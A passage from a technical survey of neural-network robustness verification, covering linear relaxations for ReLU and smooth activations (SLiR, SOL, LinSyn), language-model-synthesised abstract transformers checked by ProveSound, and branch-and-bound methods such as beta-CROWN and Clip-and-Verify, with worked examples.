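The upper line does not need to be learned. For an unstable neuron, the two-point template is the chord, which is always sound, so the exact correction is zero in every box.

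For lower lines, the two-point template is exact if the neuron is stable. If it is unstable, the line through the end points lies above ReLU, so the lower line must be a tangent instead. ReLU has only two tangents, the line 0 for negative t and the line z for positive t. Both are sound, so the correction is again zero, and only the sign of t matters. The midpoint formula from the Swish example, t = (l + u)/2, gives slope 1 if u > −l and slope 0 if u < −l, which is the minimum-area rule of DeepPoly and CROWN.

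There would therefore be almost nothing to learn. Of the 3,240 boxes, 1,600 contain unstable intervals, and in 1,560 of these the same slope is best throughout the box. The best slope varies only within the other 40, which lie along the line u = −l.

Paulsen and Wang themselves remark that there is "little need to automate" the handling of piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU. The calculation above supports this remark for lines that depend only on l and u and minimise area. The remark also holds for functions with more pieces. According to Kern and colleagues, for a given slope, one can find the line's correct height by checking the end points of the interval and the points where the function bends. For ReLU, these points are l, 0 and u, so IbexOpt is not needed. However, somebody still has to write the code for each new function, as the hand-made extension to PReLU in 2026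 showed. The two templates would have produced sound lines for PReLU without a new derivation.

The remark does not apply to the choice of lower slope, where α-CROWN gains a lot by automating the search. In the test network, h1 and h2 both have u = −l, so their slope depends on the sign of the value that the learned g happens to return. A negative value gives DeepPoly's slope 0, which proves only Query 3, and a positive value gives CROWN's slope 1, which proves none of the queries. Slope 1/2 proves Query 1, but no tangent to ReLU has that slope.

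The template α·z would suit ReLU better, with a model that predicts α and limits it to between 0 and 1. Every prediction would be sound, so the computationally intensive proof would be unnecessary. The training examples would also have to change, because lines chosen for minimum area nearly always have slope 0 or 1. One could train the model on slopes that α-CROWN found for real queries. But its only inputs would still be l and u, so its lines could prove Query 1 or Query 3 but not both.

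## SLiR: a precomputed envelope with slopes optimised per query

α-CROWN can search over the lower slopes of a ReLU because α·z is a sound lower line for every slope between 0 and 1. For curved functions such as GELU, somebody has to derive a comparable family of lines by hand, while LinSyn and the learned generator return only one pair of lines per interval. In June 2026, Kern and colleagues published SLiR (Shifting-based Linear Relaxations), which gives almost any activation function a family of sound lines that a gradient search can use.

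### The shifting formula

SLiR chooses only the slope m of a line and computes the offset from it. For an activation function f on [l, u], the upper line is m·z + b, with

b(m) = max over z in [l, u] of (f(z) − m·z).

This is the smallest offset that keeps the line from falling below f. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives the offset for the lower line. The formula gives a sound offset for every slope, so the search can change m without a new proof. The verifier recomputes the offsets for every neuron at every gradient step, so it needs a fast way to find the maximum.

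Many functions have a formula for this. If f is differentiable, f(z) − m·z reaches its maximum at l, at u, or at a critical point in between, where f′(z) = m. The derivative of the sigmoid is s·(1 − s), where s is the sigmoid's value, so the critical points satisfy a quadratic equation with solutions s = ½ ± √(¼ − m). Take the interval from the LinSyn example, [−1, 3.5], and the slope 0.204:

| z | −1 | −0.917 | 0.917 | 3.5 |
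|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(z) − 0.204z | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.527 | 0.257 |

The largest value gives the upper line 0.204z + 0.527. LinSyn finds the same line with an optimiser and then has to prove with dReal that it is a valid bound. The smallest value gives the lower line 0.204z + 0.257. Kern and colleagues derive similar formulas for tanh, sine, the exponential and several other functions.

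### The formula on ReLU

For an unstable ReLU, only the points l, 0 and u need checking, where ReLU(z) − m·z equals −m·l, 0 and (1 − m)·u respectively. The upper offset is the largest of these three values and the lower offset is the smallest.

If m is between 0 and 1, neither −m·l nor (1 − m)·u is negative, so the lower offset is 0 and the lower line is m·z. This is α-CROWN's family of lower lines, with m in place of α. The upper offset is smallest at m = u/(u − l), where −m·l = (1 − m)·u and the upper line is the chord.

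On the test network, l = −2 and u = 2, so an upper line with slope m has offset equal to the larger of 2m and 2 − 2m. Slope ½ gives the chord, 0.5z + 1. Slopes 0 and 1 give the lines 2 and z + 2, which are sound, but each lies above the chord everywhere except at one end point. Searching over upper slopes therefore doesn't tighten the upper bound for ReLU, and the bound for Query 2 stays at −0.5.

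The same code handles PReLU. If PReLU has slope 0.25 for negative inputs, the formula gives the upper line 0.625z + 0.75 on [−2, 2], and the lower line has offset 0 for any lower-line slope from 0.25 to 1.

### Building the envelope

Functions such as GELU, Swish and Mish have no simple formula for the critical points. For these, SLiR encloses f between two functions made of straight pieces, called envelopes, and computes the offsets from them:

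1. Approximate f with a series of chords, making each one as long as possible while keeping the error to about 10⁻⁴. This step uses ordinary numerical routines, so the result may not be sound.
2. For each chord, compute a proven limit on how far f rises above it, and raise the chord by that amount. Do the same from below.
3. During the search, use the upper envelope in place of f for upper lines and the lower envelope for lower lines. Only the ends of the pieces that overlap [l, u] need checking.

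Neighbouring pieces might not meet after the second step, but this is harmless because an envelope only has to stay on its own side of f.

The proof in the second step needs a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound L on the steepness of f. Between two points where f is known, f stays below both a line that rises from the left point with slope L and a line that falls to the right point with slope −L, so it cannot exceed the height where the lines cross. A method that Piyavskii published in 1972 evaluates f at the input where they cross, splits the interval there and repeats until the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

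Kern and colleagues speed this up in two ways, which the chord of Swish from z = 0 to z = 0.2 can illustrate. Swish curves upwards here and never rises above the chord, so the exact answer is 0. The chord's slope is about 0.55. Swish is never steeper than 1.1 anywhere and never steeper than 0.6 on this piece. These are the limits on its rise above the chord after evaluating only the two end points:

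| How the steepness limit is used | L = 1.1 for the whole function | L = 0.6 for this piece |
|---|---|---|
| Bound Swish minus the chord, with steepness L + 0.55 | 0.165 | 0.115 |
| Bound Swish, then subtract the chord | 0.083 | 0.010 |

### What SLiR prepares early

SLiR builds the envelopes separately for each layer and each query, before the first gradient step. They cover the range from the lowest l to the highest u in the layer, so all its neurons can share them. They remain valid when the search tightens l and u. The number of proofs depends on the number of pieces, not on the number of neurons or gradient steps.

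SLiR rebuilds its envelope for each new image. It could reuse one instead, because an envelope depends only on the activation function and the range, so one built on [−10, 10] before any query would be sound for every interval inside that range. Its error would stay near 10⁻⁴ for any l and u, whereas the learned generator needs a correction that suits the worst interval in each box. Kern and colleagues did not test this fully offline version.

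A programmer only has to supply a formula for the critical points or one or more Lipschitz constants in advance. For the single-variable functions that both tools support, SLiR needs 154 lines of code and α-CROWN needs 1,340.

### Keeping the slopes useful

A sound line can still be loose, like the upper line z + 2 for ReLU. Kern and colleagues therefore allow only slopes that occur on the convex hull of the function's graph over [l, u]. They prove that for any line with a slope outside this range, there is a tighter line with a slope inside it. For ReLU, the allowed lower slopes are 0 to 1, and the only allowed upper slope is the chord's. Other ranges are much narrower than 0 to 1, such as 0.057 to 0.125 for the upper slope in one example with the log-log function.

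The search adjusts a number θ instead of the slope itself, and sigmoid(θ) sets how far the slope lies between the two ends of its range, so no step can leave the range. On six MNIST networks with 100 images each, the full method proved 360 images robust. Adjusting the slopes directly reduced this to 346, and allowing every slope that f has on the interval reduced it to 340. Without the two improvements to Piyavskii's method, the total was 356.

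This search could work poorly for ReLU, which the experiments do not cover. The minimum-area slopes that SLiR starts from are nearly always 0 or 1 for ReLU, and the sigmoid is almost flat near those values. By default, SLiR moves a starting slope of 0 to 0.000001 (θ = −13.8), then takes 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.05. An optimiser such as Adam changes θ by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the slope would end at about 0.000003. On Query 1, a search that starts from slope 0 would therefore fail, while α-CROWN's direct steps quickly prove the property. Starting nearer the middle of the range would avoid the problem.

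### How good can a fixed line be?

SLiR finds its starting lines with 100 gradient steps that reduce the area between them. Biktairov and Deshmukh had already shown in *SOL* (2023) how to bring this area as close to the minimum as desired. They proved that an upper line minimises the area exactly when it touches the convex hull of the graph at the midpoint of the interval. For the lower line of a ReLU, the same condition gives the minimum-area rule.

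SOL finds the best line for a set of sample points, as LinSyn does, but uses a Lipschitz constant instead of a solver to check that the line bounds the function between those points. Wherever the line is too close to the function for the check to succeed, SOL adds more samples and tries again. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, SOL's lines were about ten times closer to the optimum than LinSyn's, and SOL took a third of the time.

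The extra precision hardly improved verification. On the six networks from the LinSyn experiments, SOL certified at most 2 percentage points more of the images than LinSyn, although it took only about a quarter of the time. Reducing the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ narrowed the output ranges by less than 1%.

Lines with a much larger area can even give a better output bound. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give an example with two sigmoid neurons whose inputs are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, as for h1 and h2 in the test network. The property holds if the output is always positive:

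| Lines for both neurons | Slope | Area between the lines | Output range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum area | 0.204 | 0.2 | −0.079 to 6.073 |
| Tangents at the end points | 0.105 | 1.4 | 0.177 to 5.817 |

The tangents bound the sigmoid less tightly, but they are flatter, so the output bound varies less with the inputs, and the property can be proved only with the tangents.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measure tightness by the certified radius of the whole network. Finding the best lines by this measure is a non-convex problem, but they solve it in two special cases, using a gradient search for networks with one hidden layer and a provably optimal fixed rule for networks without negative weights. In these cases, the certified radii were up to 251% larger than those of three earlier tools. The second case is unusually easy because no output can fall when an input rises, so even interval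 propagation finds the exact limits of each output.

### SLiR's results

Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on the convolutional networks from the LinSyn and learned-generator experiments, with the same images and allowed changes. They ran 20 gradient steps for the lower output bounds and 20 for the upper ones, on four processor cores. The counts in the table are out of all 100 images, while the percentages in the earlier CIFAR-10 tables are higher because those tables leave out misclassified images. The upper limit again comes from an attack.

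| Network | Best earlier method | SLiR before the search | SLiR after the search | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AtanSq | 16 (learned generator) | 18 | 25 | 88 |
| MNIST, GELU | 73 (SOL) | 72 | 75 | 92 |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 11 (learned generator) | 81 | 86 | 95 |
| MNIST, log-log | 24 (SOL) | 23 | 32 | 85 |
| MNIST, Mish | 28 (learned generator) | 63 | 66 | 92 |
| MNIST, Swish | 76 (SOL, LinSyn) | 76 | 76 | 86 |
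| CIFAR-10, AtanSq | 14 (learned generator) | 15 | 16 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 20 (SOL, LinSyn) | 20 | 21 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10, LiSHT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10, log-log | 27 (SOL, LinSyn) | 26 | 28 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, Mish | 19 (learned generator) | 19 | 20 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 24 (SOL) | 23 | 23 | 61 |

The paper reports that SLiR verifies up to 7.8 times as many properties as the best earlier method. That figure comes from LiSHT on MNIST, where SLiR proved 86 images robust and the best earlier method proved 11. But the median gain is only about 5%, excluding the network on which every method scored zero. SLiR tied with the best earlier method on Swish for MNIST and proved one image fewer than SOL on Swish for CIFAR-10.

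The large gains on LiSHT and Mish also come mostly from the starting lines rather than the slope search. The search added at most 9 verified images per network on MNIST and at most 2 on CIFAR-10. Kern and colleagues suggest that the intervals [l, u] were wider on MNIST, which would leave more slopes to choose from.

Even without the search, SLiR took 308 to 958 seconds to verify an MNIST network's images using only the starting lines, compared with 7 to 45 for α-CROWN and 114 to 183 for the learned generator. With the search included, SLiR took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as α-CROWN on four of the MNIST networks. It was faster on Mish, taking 6,213 seconds compared with α-CROWN's 16,172, because α-CROWN breaks Mish into many simple operations and so has a much deeper network to analyse. On log-log, α-CROWN failed with a numerical error. All these times are rough, because one of SLiR's runs took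 958 seconds in one experiment and 666 in another with the same settings.

A second experiment compares the exact formula with the envelope on three MNIST networks that have six layers of 500 neurons each. ELU is a variant of ReLU that curves towards −1 for negative inputs. The results are for 100 images, after the search:

| Method | Sigmoid | Tanh | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 33 in 3,185 s | 20 in 3,579 s | not supported |
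| SLiR, exact formula | 33 in 4,966 s | 21 in 4,953 s | 64 in 4,730 s |
| SLiR, envelope | 31 in 5,942 s | 21 in 11,364 s | 64 in 7,137 s |

On sigmoid and tanh, for which α-CROWN has hand-derived families of lines, SLiR with the exact formula completed one more proof in total than α-CROWN and took about 1.5 times as long. Its advantage there is that it needs no hand-derived lines. Using the envelope instead of the formula lost two proofs on the sigmoid network and more than doubled the time on the tanh network, because every extra piece adds points to check.

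### A lookup table for splitting points

GenBaB, the verifier by Shi and colleagues, uses the same table of splitting points for many queries, whereas SLiR does not reuse its envelopes in this way. Each entry is the point p that minimises the total area between the lines when separate lines enclose the function on [l, p] and [p, u]. GenBaB recomputes these lines during verification.

Using the table instead of always splitting in the middle raised the number of proofs from 74 to 82, from 59 to 65 and from 36 to 39 on three GELU networks, each tested on 100 hard queries. On sigmoid and tanh networks, it added at most one proof. A ReLU needs no such table because splitting at 0 makes both parts exactly linear.

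### ReLU slopes for products in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply pairs of varying quantities in their attention layers. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, bound these products by adding a ReLU to the calculation and relaxing that ReLU.

Suppose that x and y each range over [−1, 1]. Two planes bound the product x·y from above, x − y + 1 and y − x + 1. The smaller of the two is the tighter bound at every point, but it is not linear. It can be written with a ReLU:

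min(x − y + 1, y − x + 1) = x − y + 1 − ReLU(2x − 2y).

The ReLU is subtracted, so an upper bound on the product needs only the ReLU's lower line, α·(2x − 2y). The resulting bound is (1 − 2α)·(x − y) + 1, which is the first plane for α = 0 and the second for α = 1. Either plane alone gives 1.5 − x·y a lower bound of −1.5, which is too low to prove that the expression is positive. With α = ½, the upper bound on the product is the constant 1, so the lower bound on the expression is 0.5, its exact minimum.

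Their method, BuFFeT, has two versions. One sets α by DeepPoly's minimum-area rule, and the other optimises it by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does. If the verifier uses only the separate ranges of x and y, as the printed formulas suggest, the ReLU's input range is always symmetric around zero (here from −4 to 4). Then u = −l, and the planes tie under the minimum-area rule. The rule-based version gave different results from the baseline, so the implementation presumably uses tighter limits. Shi and colleagues had already made the planes that the optimised version searches over adjustable in 2024, by taking weighted averages, though they did not mention ReLU.

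Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on ten transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative, with 140 queries for each. The verifier searched for the largest change to one word's numerical representation that it could prove harmless. The baseline, CrownBaF, always uses the plane that corresponds to α = 0. On models with one layer, the baseline and the rule-based and optimised versions of BuFFeT gave similar results. With six layers, the rule-based version certified changes up to 1.8 times as large as the baseline's, and the optimised version up to 3.6 times.

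The rule added 10% to 70% to the running time, while the search took 34 to 97 times as long as the baseline. On one of the six-layer models, the search raised the average time per query from 11 seconds to 974. The rule did worse than the baseline in a few cases, and the search did worse in one. The search starts from random slopes, and in one example it needed about 600 steps to match the baseline's bound. Liu and colleagues propose starting from the baseline's slopes instead. If the verifier also kept the best bound found, the search could then never do worse than the baseline on a given query.

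## Automatic synthesis of bounding rules as programs

LinSyn, the learned generator and SLiR compute bounding lines automatically, but people wrote the procedures that produce them. Researchers at the University of Illinois instead treat the bounding rule as a short program that a language model can write and a solver can prove sound. A related method from the same university builds families of sound bounds and searches them using gradients, but it has so far been applied only to ordinary programs.

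### Abstract transformers

An abstract transformer is the rule a verifier uses to turn bounds on an operation's inputs into bounds on its output. The term comes from abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977.

A generator function returns only lines, while a transformer returns everything the verifier stores for a neuron. DeepPoly stores numeric limits l and u, and linear expressions L and U that bound the neuron from below and above. A transformer is sound if the true output satisfies the returned bounds whenever the true inputs satisfy the input bounds. If the transformer for every operation is sound, the bounds for the whole network are sound, because each layer's output bounds are the next layer's input bounds.

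### The ReLU rule in ConstraintFlow

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024), in *ConstraintFlow*, presented a language for writing such rules. A verifier takes tens of lines in it, compared with thousands in existing libraries. The programmer declares which bounds the verifier stores and then writes one rule per operation. Each rule describes a single representative neuron, whose input is called `prev`. Slightly rearranged, the DeepPoly rule for ReLU is:

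```
Relu -> (prev[u] < 0) ? (0, 0, 0, 0) :
        ((prev[l] > 0) ? (prev[l], prev[u], prev, prev) :
        (0, prev[u], 0, prev[u] * (prev - prev[l]) / (prev[u] - prev[l])))
```

The notation `condition ? A : B` means A if the condition is true and B otherwise. The last line covers unstable neurons. For h1 in the test network, with l = −2 and u = 2, it returns the limits 0 and 2, the lower line 0 and the chord 0.5·z + 1. This version always uses lower slope 0 instead of the minimum-area choice.

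The rule is sound but looser than necessary when l is exactly 0, as it is for h3. Neither of the first two conditions holds, so h3 gets the lower line 0, even though h3 = z for every allowed input. The lower bound on h3 − h1, whose true minimum is 0, drops from −1 to −2. A proof of soundness does not detect this kind of precision loss.

### Proving a rule for every network

A rule must be sound for all networks, which no amount of testing can establish. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, describe ProveSound, an engine that reduces the problem to a finite question. It builds a "symbolic network" that contains only the neurons the rule refers to, with unknowns in place of their values and bounds. To check the chord, it asks the SMT solver Z3 for numbers l, u, z and h that satisfy three conditions:

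- l < 0 < u and l ≤ z ≤ u, so the neuron is unstable and its incoming limits are correct
- h = max(0, z)
- h > u·(z − l)/(u − l), so the output breaks the upper bound

No such numbers exist, so the chord is sound for every unstable ReLU in every network. ProveSound checks the other returned bounds in the same way.

Rules for weighted sums are harder to prove because a neuron can have any number of inputs. ProveSound therefore proves them only up to a maximum layer width, but for any number of layers. The main experiments used a maximum of 2,048 neurons, and the largest used 8,192, which allows over 64 million weights per layer. Back-substitution adds a loop of unknown length, for which the programmer must supply an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout. For a lower bound, the invariant is that the expression never exceeds the neuron's value. The solver checks that this holds at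 the start and after each substitution.

Singh and colleagues wrote DeepPoly rules for five more functions, including HardSigmoid, HardTanh and HardSwish, which approximate smooth functions with simpler pieces. ProveSound verified each rule in 2 to 5 seconds. When the researchers inserted random errors, ProveSound found them in under a second.

The engine can also check variants of known rules, which the original pen-and-paper proofs do not cover. One variant of DeepPoly saves time by stopping back-substitution after two layers. Another, SymPoly, gives an unstable ReLU the lower line ½·(1 + ε)·z, where ε can be any number from −1 to 1. α-CROWN searches this same family of slopes.

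But a verified rule can be very loose. For an interval [l, u] with l below −3 and u between 0 and 3, the printed HardSwish rule has the upper line f(u)·(z − l), which lacks a division by u − l. On [−4, 2], this line reaches 10 at z = 2, where HardSwish is 1.67. Dividing by u − l gives the chord, which is also sound and is exact at z = 2.

### Rules written by language models

Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, use a language model to write the rules:

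1. The prompt describes the activation function, DeepPoly's four bounds and the grammar of ConstraintFlow, and gives two finished rules as examples. The model returns several candidates.
2. A parser checks each candidate for errors such as unmatched brackets or undefined names. A second model tries to repair any that it finds.
3. ProveSound tries to prove the candidate sound. If it succeeds, the search ends.
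4. Otherwise, the solver returns counterexamples and a cost function scores the candidate. The candidate with the lowest cost goes into the next prompt, together with its counterexamples.

One rejected rule for HardSigmoid had an extra factor of l in an upper bounding line. The solver found a counterexample at l = −4, u = 2 and z = 1.5, where the line's value is −5/18, below the function's value of 3/4.

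The cost measures how badly a rule fails. Let l′, u′, L′ and U′ be the bounds that the candidate returns for an activation function f. The violation at a point z is

v(z) = max(0, f(z) − u′) + max(0, l′ − f(z)) + max(0, f(z) − U′(z)) + max(0, L′(z) − f(z)).

Each term is zero unless f(z) violates the corresponding bound. The cost is the largest value of w(z)·v(z) over the sample points in all the counterexample intervals. The weight w(z) is proportional to log(1 + e^|f′(z)|), so it is larger where f is steeper. The weights on each interval add up to 1.

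HardSigmoid is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and z/6 + ½ in between. For intervals that contain both bends, an early candidate used the line (z − l)/(u − l) as both the lower and the upper bound:

| Counterexample | Largest violation | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−4, 4] | 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.014 |
| [−5, 4] | 0.222 | 0.103 | 0.023 |
| [−5, 5] | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.019 |

The cost is the largest product, 0.023. The weights make little difference here because they are similar on [−4, 4], at 0.114 on the slope and 0.101 on the flat parts. The lines (z + 3)/7 and (z + 4)/7 are both sound on that interval.

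Gu and colleagues prove that the search reaches a sound rule after finitely many steps if every step lowers the cost by at least a fixed amount. They set this amount to 0.0001, so a search that starts at a cost of 0.023 can take at most 230 such steps. The theorem does not guarantee that the language model will find these improvements, and in practice the search stops after a maximum number of attempts.

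The cost also does not measure tightness. Every sound rule has cost 0, including one that returns only constants, and the search accepts the first one it finds.

### What the models produced

Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Newer models have since overtaken all four. On HardSigmoid, GPT-5 found a sound rule without any counterexamples, and GPT-4o needed several rounds. The other two needed considerably more repairs and feedback. The researchers ran each task several times and reported only the best run, so the results do not show how often a run succeeds.

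They also tested Llama with parts of the system removed. Without the cost function, most of its rules were valid programs but unsound. When they also removed the repair step, many of the rules were not valid programs. Without the cost function, the model had only the repair messages, so it apparently received no counterexamples either. The comparison therefore does not show how much the cost function adds beyond counterexamples.

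For the precision tests, the verifier used GPT-5's rules on correctly classified images, with an allowed change of 0.005 per pixel. These are some of the results on MNIST:

| Activation function | Network | Proved: generated rule | Proved: hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 layers of 200 | 86% | 86% |
| HardTanh | 3 layers of 100 | 23% | 23% |
| ReLU6 | 3 layers of 100 | 73% | – |
| HardSigmoid | 3 layers of 100 | 23% | – |
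| HardSwish | 3 layers of 100 | 19% | – |
| GELU | 3 layers of 100 | 94% | – |
| ELU | 3 layers of 100 | 14% | – |

The low figures are hard to interpret without an attack to give an upper limit on how many images could be proved robust. Some high figures are also doubtful. On nine-layer HardSigmoid networks, the verifier proved 100% of the images robust, although deeper networks are usually harder to verify. A network whose output barely changes with its input would give this result.

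Z3 cannot handle GELU, ELU or the sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues checked the rules for these functions by hand. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 and then rises, but they describe it as monotonic and take GELU(l) and GELU(u) as its numeric limits. On [−3, −0.1] the rule would give a lower limit of −0.004 and an upper limit of −0.046, which is an empty range. The numeric limits are therefore unsound unless the code differs from the description, though the lines in the GELU rule are sound.

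Because the search has no incentive to find tight bounds, it can return loose ones, as in the sigmoid rule. On any interval that contains 0, the rule's lower and upper lines are the constants 0 and 1. On [−1, 3.5], the interval from the LinSyn example, even interval propagation gives tighter bounds, 0.27 and 0.97.

### Gains for ReLU and for other functions

For ReLU, the generated rule was equivalent to the hand-written one and verified the same share of images on every ReLU network tested. The hand-written rule was probably in the model's training data.

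A generated rule could use the bounds of earlier neurons as well as l and u, but this would not help with Queries 1 and 3, whose networks are identical up to the output. Suppose the rule's lower lines for h1 and h2, written in terms of the inputs, add up to p·x1 + q·x2 + c. Both neurons output 0 at the zero input, so c is at most 0. The bound for Query 3 can then be positive only if p is below ½, and the bound for Query 1 only if p is above ½. A rule that fixes one lower line per neuron before the query is known therefore cannot prove both queries from those lines.

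Automatic synthesis is more useful for functions that lack a rule, since it could replace derivations such as the one for PReLU. However, the published examples are less new than the paper suggests. Gu and colleagues state that HardSigmoid had no globally sound DeepPoly rule, but Singh and colleagues had verified one seven months earlier. The prompt even lists helper functions from their hand-written HardSwish rule. Shi and colleagues had also already derived linear bounds for GELU by hand.

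HardSigmoid also equals ReLU(z/6 + ½) − ReLU(z/6 − ½), so an existing ReLU verifier can handle it. On [−4, 4], bounding the two ReLUs separately gives the upper line 0.146z + 0.583. The tightest upper line for the whole function is 0.143z + 0.571, which is only about 2% lower at z = 0.

### Families of sound bounds for ordinary programs

α-CROWN searches a family of lines that people derived for ReLU. Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, construct such families automatically for assignments in ordinary computer programs. A program analyser keeps linear inequalities about the variables and updates them at each assignment. ELINA, a standard library for this, has one fixed update for each kind of assignment.

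Suppose that the analyser knows that x ≤ 10, y ≥ 1 and x − y ≤ −1, and the program then replaces x with x − y. The separate limits on x and y show only that the new x is at most 9, which is also ELINA's result. The third inequality shows that it is at most −1. The new method gives the third inequality a weight λ and the separate limits a weight of 1 − λ:

new x ≤ 9·(1 − λ) − λ = 9 − 10λ.

A gradient search starts at λ = 0 and lowers the bound from 9 to 6, then 3, and finally −1. Every λ from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time, as with Wong and Kolter's dual.

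The procedure for building the family is fixed ahead of time, but the analyser rebuilds the family at each assignment because the family depends on the current inequalities. The method covers assignments with linear or quadratic expressions, and sequences of such assignments. The family always contains the tightest possible bound for linear assignments, but may not for quadratic ones.

All the experiments used ordinary programs, 57 in total. For linear assignments, Gomber and colleagues compared the results at 237 points in these programs. Five gradient steps per update gave the same bounds as solving linear programs, in less than a third of the time:

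| Inequalities that the analyser keeps | ELINA | Linear programs | Five gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on differences (Zones) | 19 s | 230 s | 72 s |
| Limits on sums and differences (Octagons) | 20 s | 350 s | 111 s |

With quadratic assignments included, the method improved on ELINA at 135 of the 237 points for Zones and at 113 for Octagons. For Polyhedra, which allow any linear inequality, it improved on ELINA at 45 of 195 points. Choosing the weights at random gave no improvement over the starting point.

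The construction also extends to branches in a program, such as ReLU, by taking the worst bound over all of them. Applying it by hand to the test network gives four cases and the exact minimum of 0.5 for all three queries. But the number of cases doubles with every unstable neuron, and the existing implementation applies the method only to assignments.

### What the soundness proofs assume

ProveSound's proofs concern exact real numbers, whereas verifiers usually compute with rounded ones. On [−2, 1], the chord of ReLU is (z + 2)/3, which serves as the upper bound. If a program rounds the slope to two decimal places, the line becomes 0.33·(z + 2), which is 0.99 at z = 1, below ReLU's value of 1. Real programs keep many more digits, but rounding can still make a bound invalid. The original DeepPoly avoids this by rounding its coefficients outwards, but the ConstraintFlow rule does not include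 this step. The soundness theorem of Gomber and colleagues also treats all values as real numbers.

If a rule calls an external solver, for example to minimise an expression, ProveSound assumes that the solver's answer is correct.

The proof covers only the rule as written, not the program that runs. According to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), applying a rule neuron by neuron takes far too much computation, so a compiler translates it into operations on whole layers. A mistake in that translation could make the verifier unsound even if the rule is correct.

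## How verifiers combine relaxations with case splitting

A negative lower bound neither proves nor disproves the property, so a verifier that has only one relaxation must stop without an answer. A verifier that uses branch and bound can continue by splitting the query into cases, bounding each case, and splitting again wherever the bound is still negative. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best tools combine this search with linear bound propagation on a GPU.

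### Proving Query 2 by cases

The verifier can split on an unstable ReLU neuron, fixing it as on in one case and off in the other. The neuron is then linear in both cases, so its relaxation error disappears.

Query 2 asks whether 2.5 − h1 − h2 is always positive, and the chords alone give a bound of −0.5. Splitting h1 and then h2 gives:

| Case | Output is at least | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 |
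| h1 off | 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5 |
| h1 on | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |

The first split proves the "off" case. The bound for the "on" case stays at −0.5 because the chord of h2 still allows h2 = 1 at x = (1, 1), where h2 is actually 0. Splitting h2 in the "on" case completes the proof with three final cases instead of all four on/off patterns.

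When a bound fails to prove the property, the verifier can also run the real network at the input where the bound is lowest. If the output there is negative or zero, the verifier has found a violation and can stop. Otherwise the search continues. It must end, because once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, only a linear program remains to be solved. Verifiers with this guarantee are called complete. They can still take a long time, since every extra split can double the number of cases.

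### β-CROWN: using the split as a constraint

The proof of Query 2 replaced h1 with 0 in one case and z1 in the other, but still minimised over the whole input square, including inputs that contradict the case. This was enough to prove Query 2, but it is not enough for Query 1, h1 + h2 − h3 + 1.5.

Before any split, lower slopes of 1/2 prove Query 1 with the exact bound of 0.5. Now suppose that h1 is off and h2 has lower slope α2. The output is at least

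(α2 − 1)·x1 − α2·x2 + 0.5,

and its minimum over the square is −0.5 for every α2 between 0 and 1. The "on" case also gives −0.5, so the split has destroyed a proof that the verifier already had.

The bound does not yet use the fact that h1 is off only if x1 + x2 ≤ 0. With α2 = 1/2, the bound is 0.5 − 0.5·(x1 + x2), which is lowest at (1, 1), where h1 is on. To use the constraint, the verifier adds β·(x1 + x2) to the bound for some β ≥ 0. This term is never positive for inputs in the "off" case, so the sum is still a sound lower bound for them. With β = 1/2, the input terms cancel and the bound is 0.5 again. In the "on" case, subtracting the same term gives the same result.

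β-CROWN, published in 2021, builds this into back-substitution. As Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain, it gives each split constraint a multiplier β and optimises the multipliers together with the slopes α. Any non-negative β gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time, as in α-CROWN. Akinwande and colleagues extend the approach to neural networks that control physical systems. Their algorithm splits the controller's neurons and also subdivides the linear enclosures of the system's motion.

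### Clip-and-Verify: tightening the hidden layers

β-CROWN could also tighten l and u for the hidden neurons in every case, but there are usually far more hidden neurons than outputs. According to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, existing implementations therefore keep the l and u from before the first split and optimise only the output bound. Their own method updates l and u cheaply, using constraints that bound propagation has already produced.

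One source of constraints is a failed output bound. For Query 2, the first bound is 0.5 − x1, which is positive wherever x1 < 0.5. That part of the input set needs no more work, so the verifier can shrink the range of x1 to [0.5, 1] and try again:

1. Both z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 now lie in [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2].
2. The chords become 0.8·z1 + 0.4 and 0.8·z2 + 0.4, which add up to 1.6·x1 + 0.8.
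3. The output is at least 1.7 − 1.6·x1, which is 0.1 at x1 = 1.

This proves Query 2 without splitting any neuron. Zhou and colleagues call the step relaxed clipping and use it while splitting the input set. Each half inherits the constraint from the box it came from.

Relaxed clipping can fail when the constraint runs diagonally. The condition x1 + x2 ≥ 0 removes half of the input square, but the smallest box around the remaining triangle is the whole square. Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each neuron's bounds. For example, it raises the lower bound l of a later neuron with input 2·x1 + x2 from −3 to −1.

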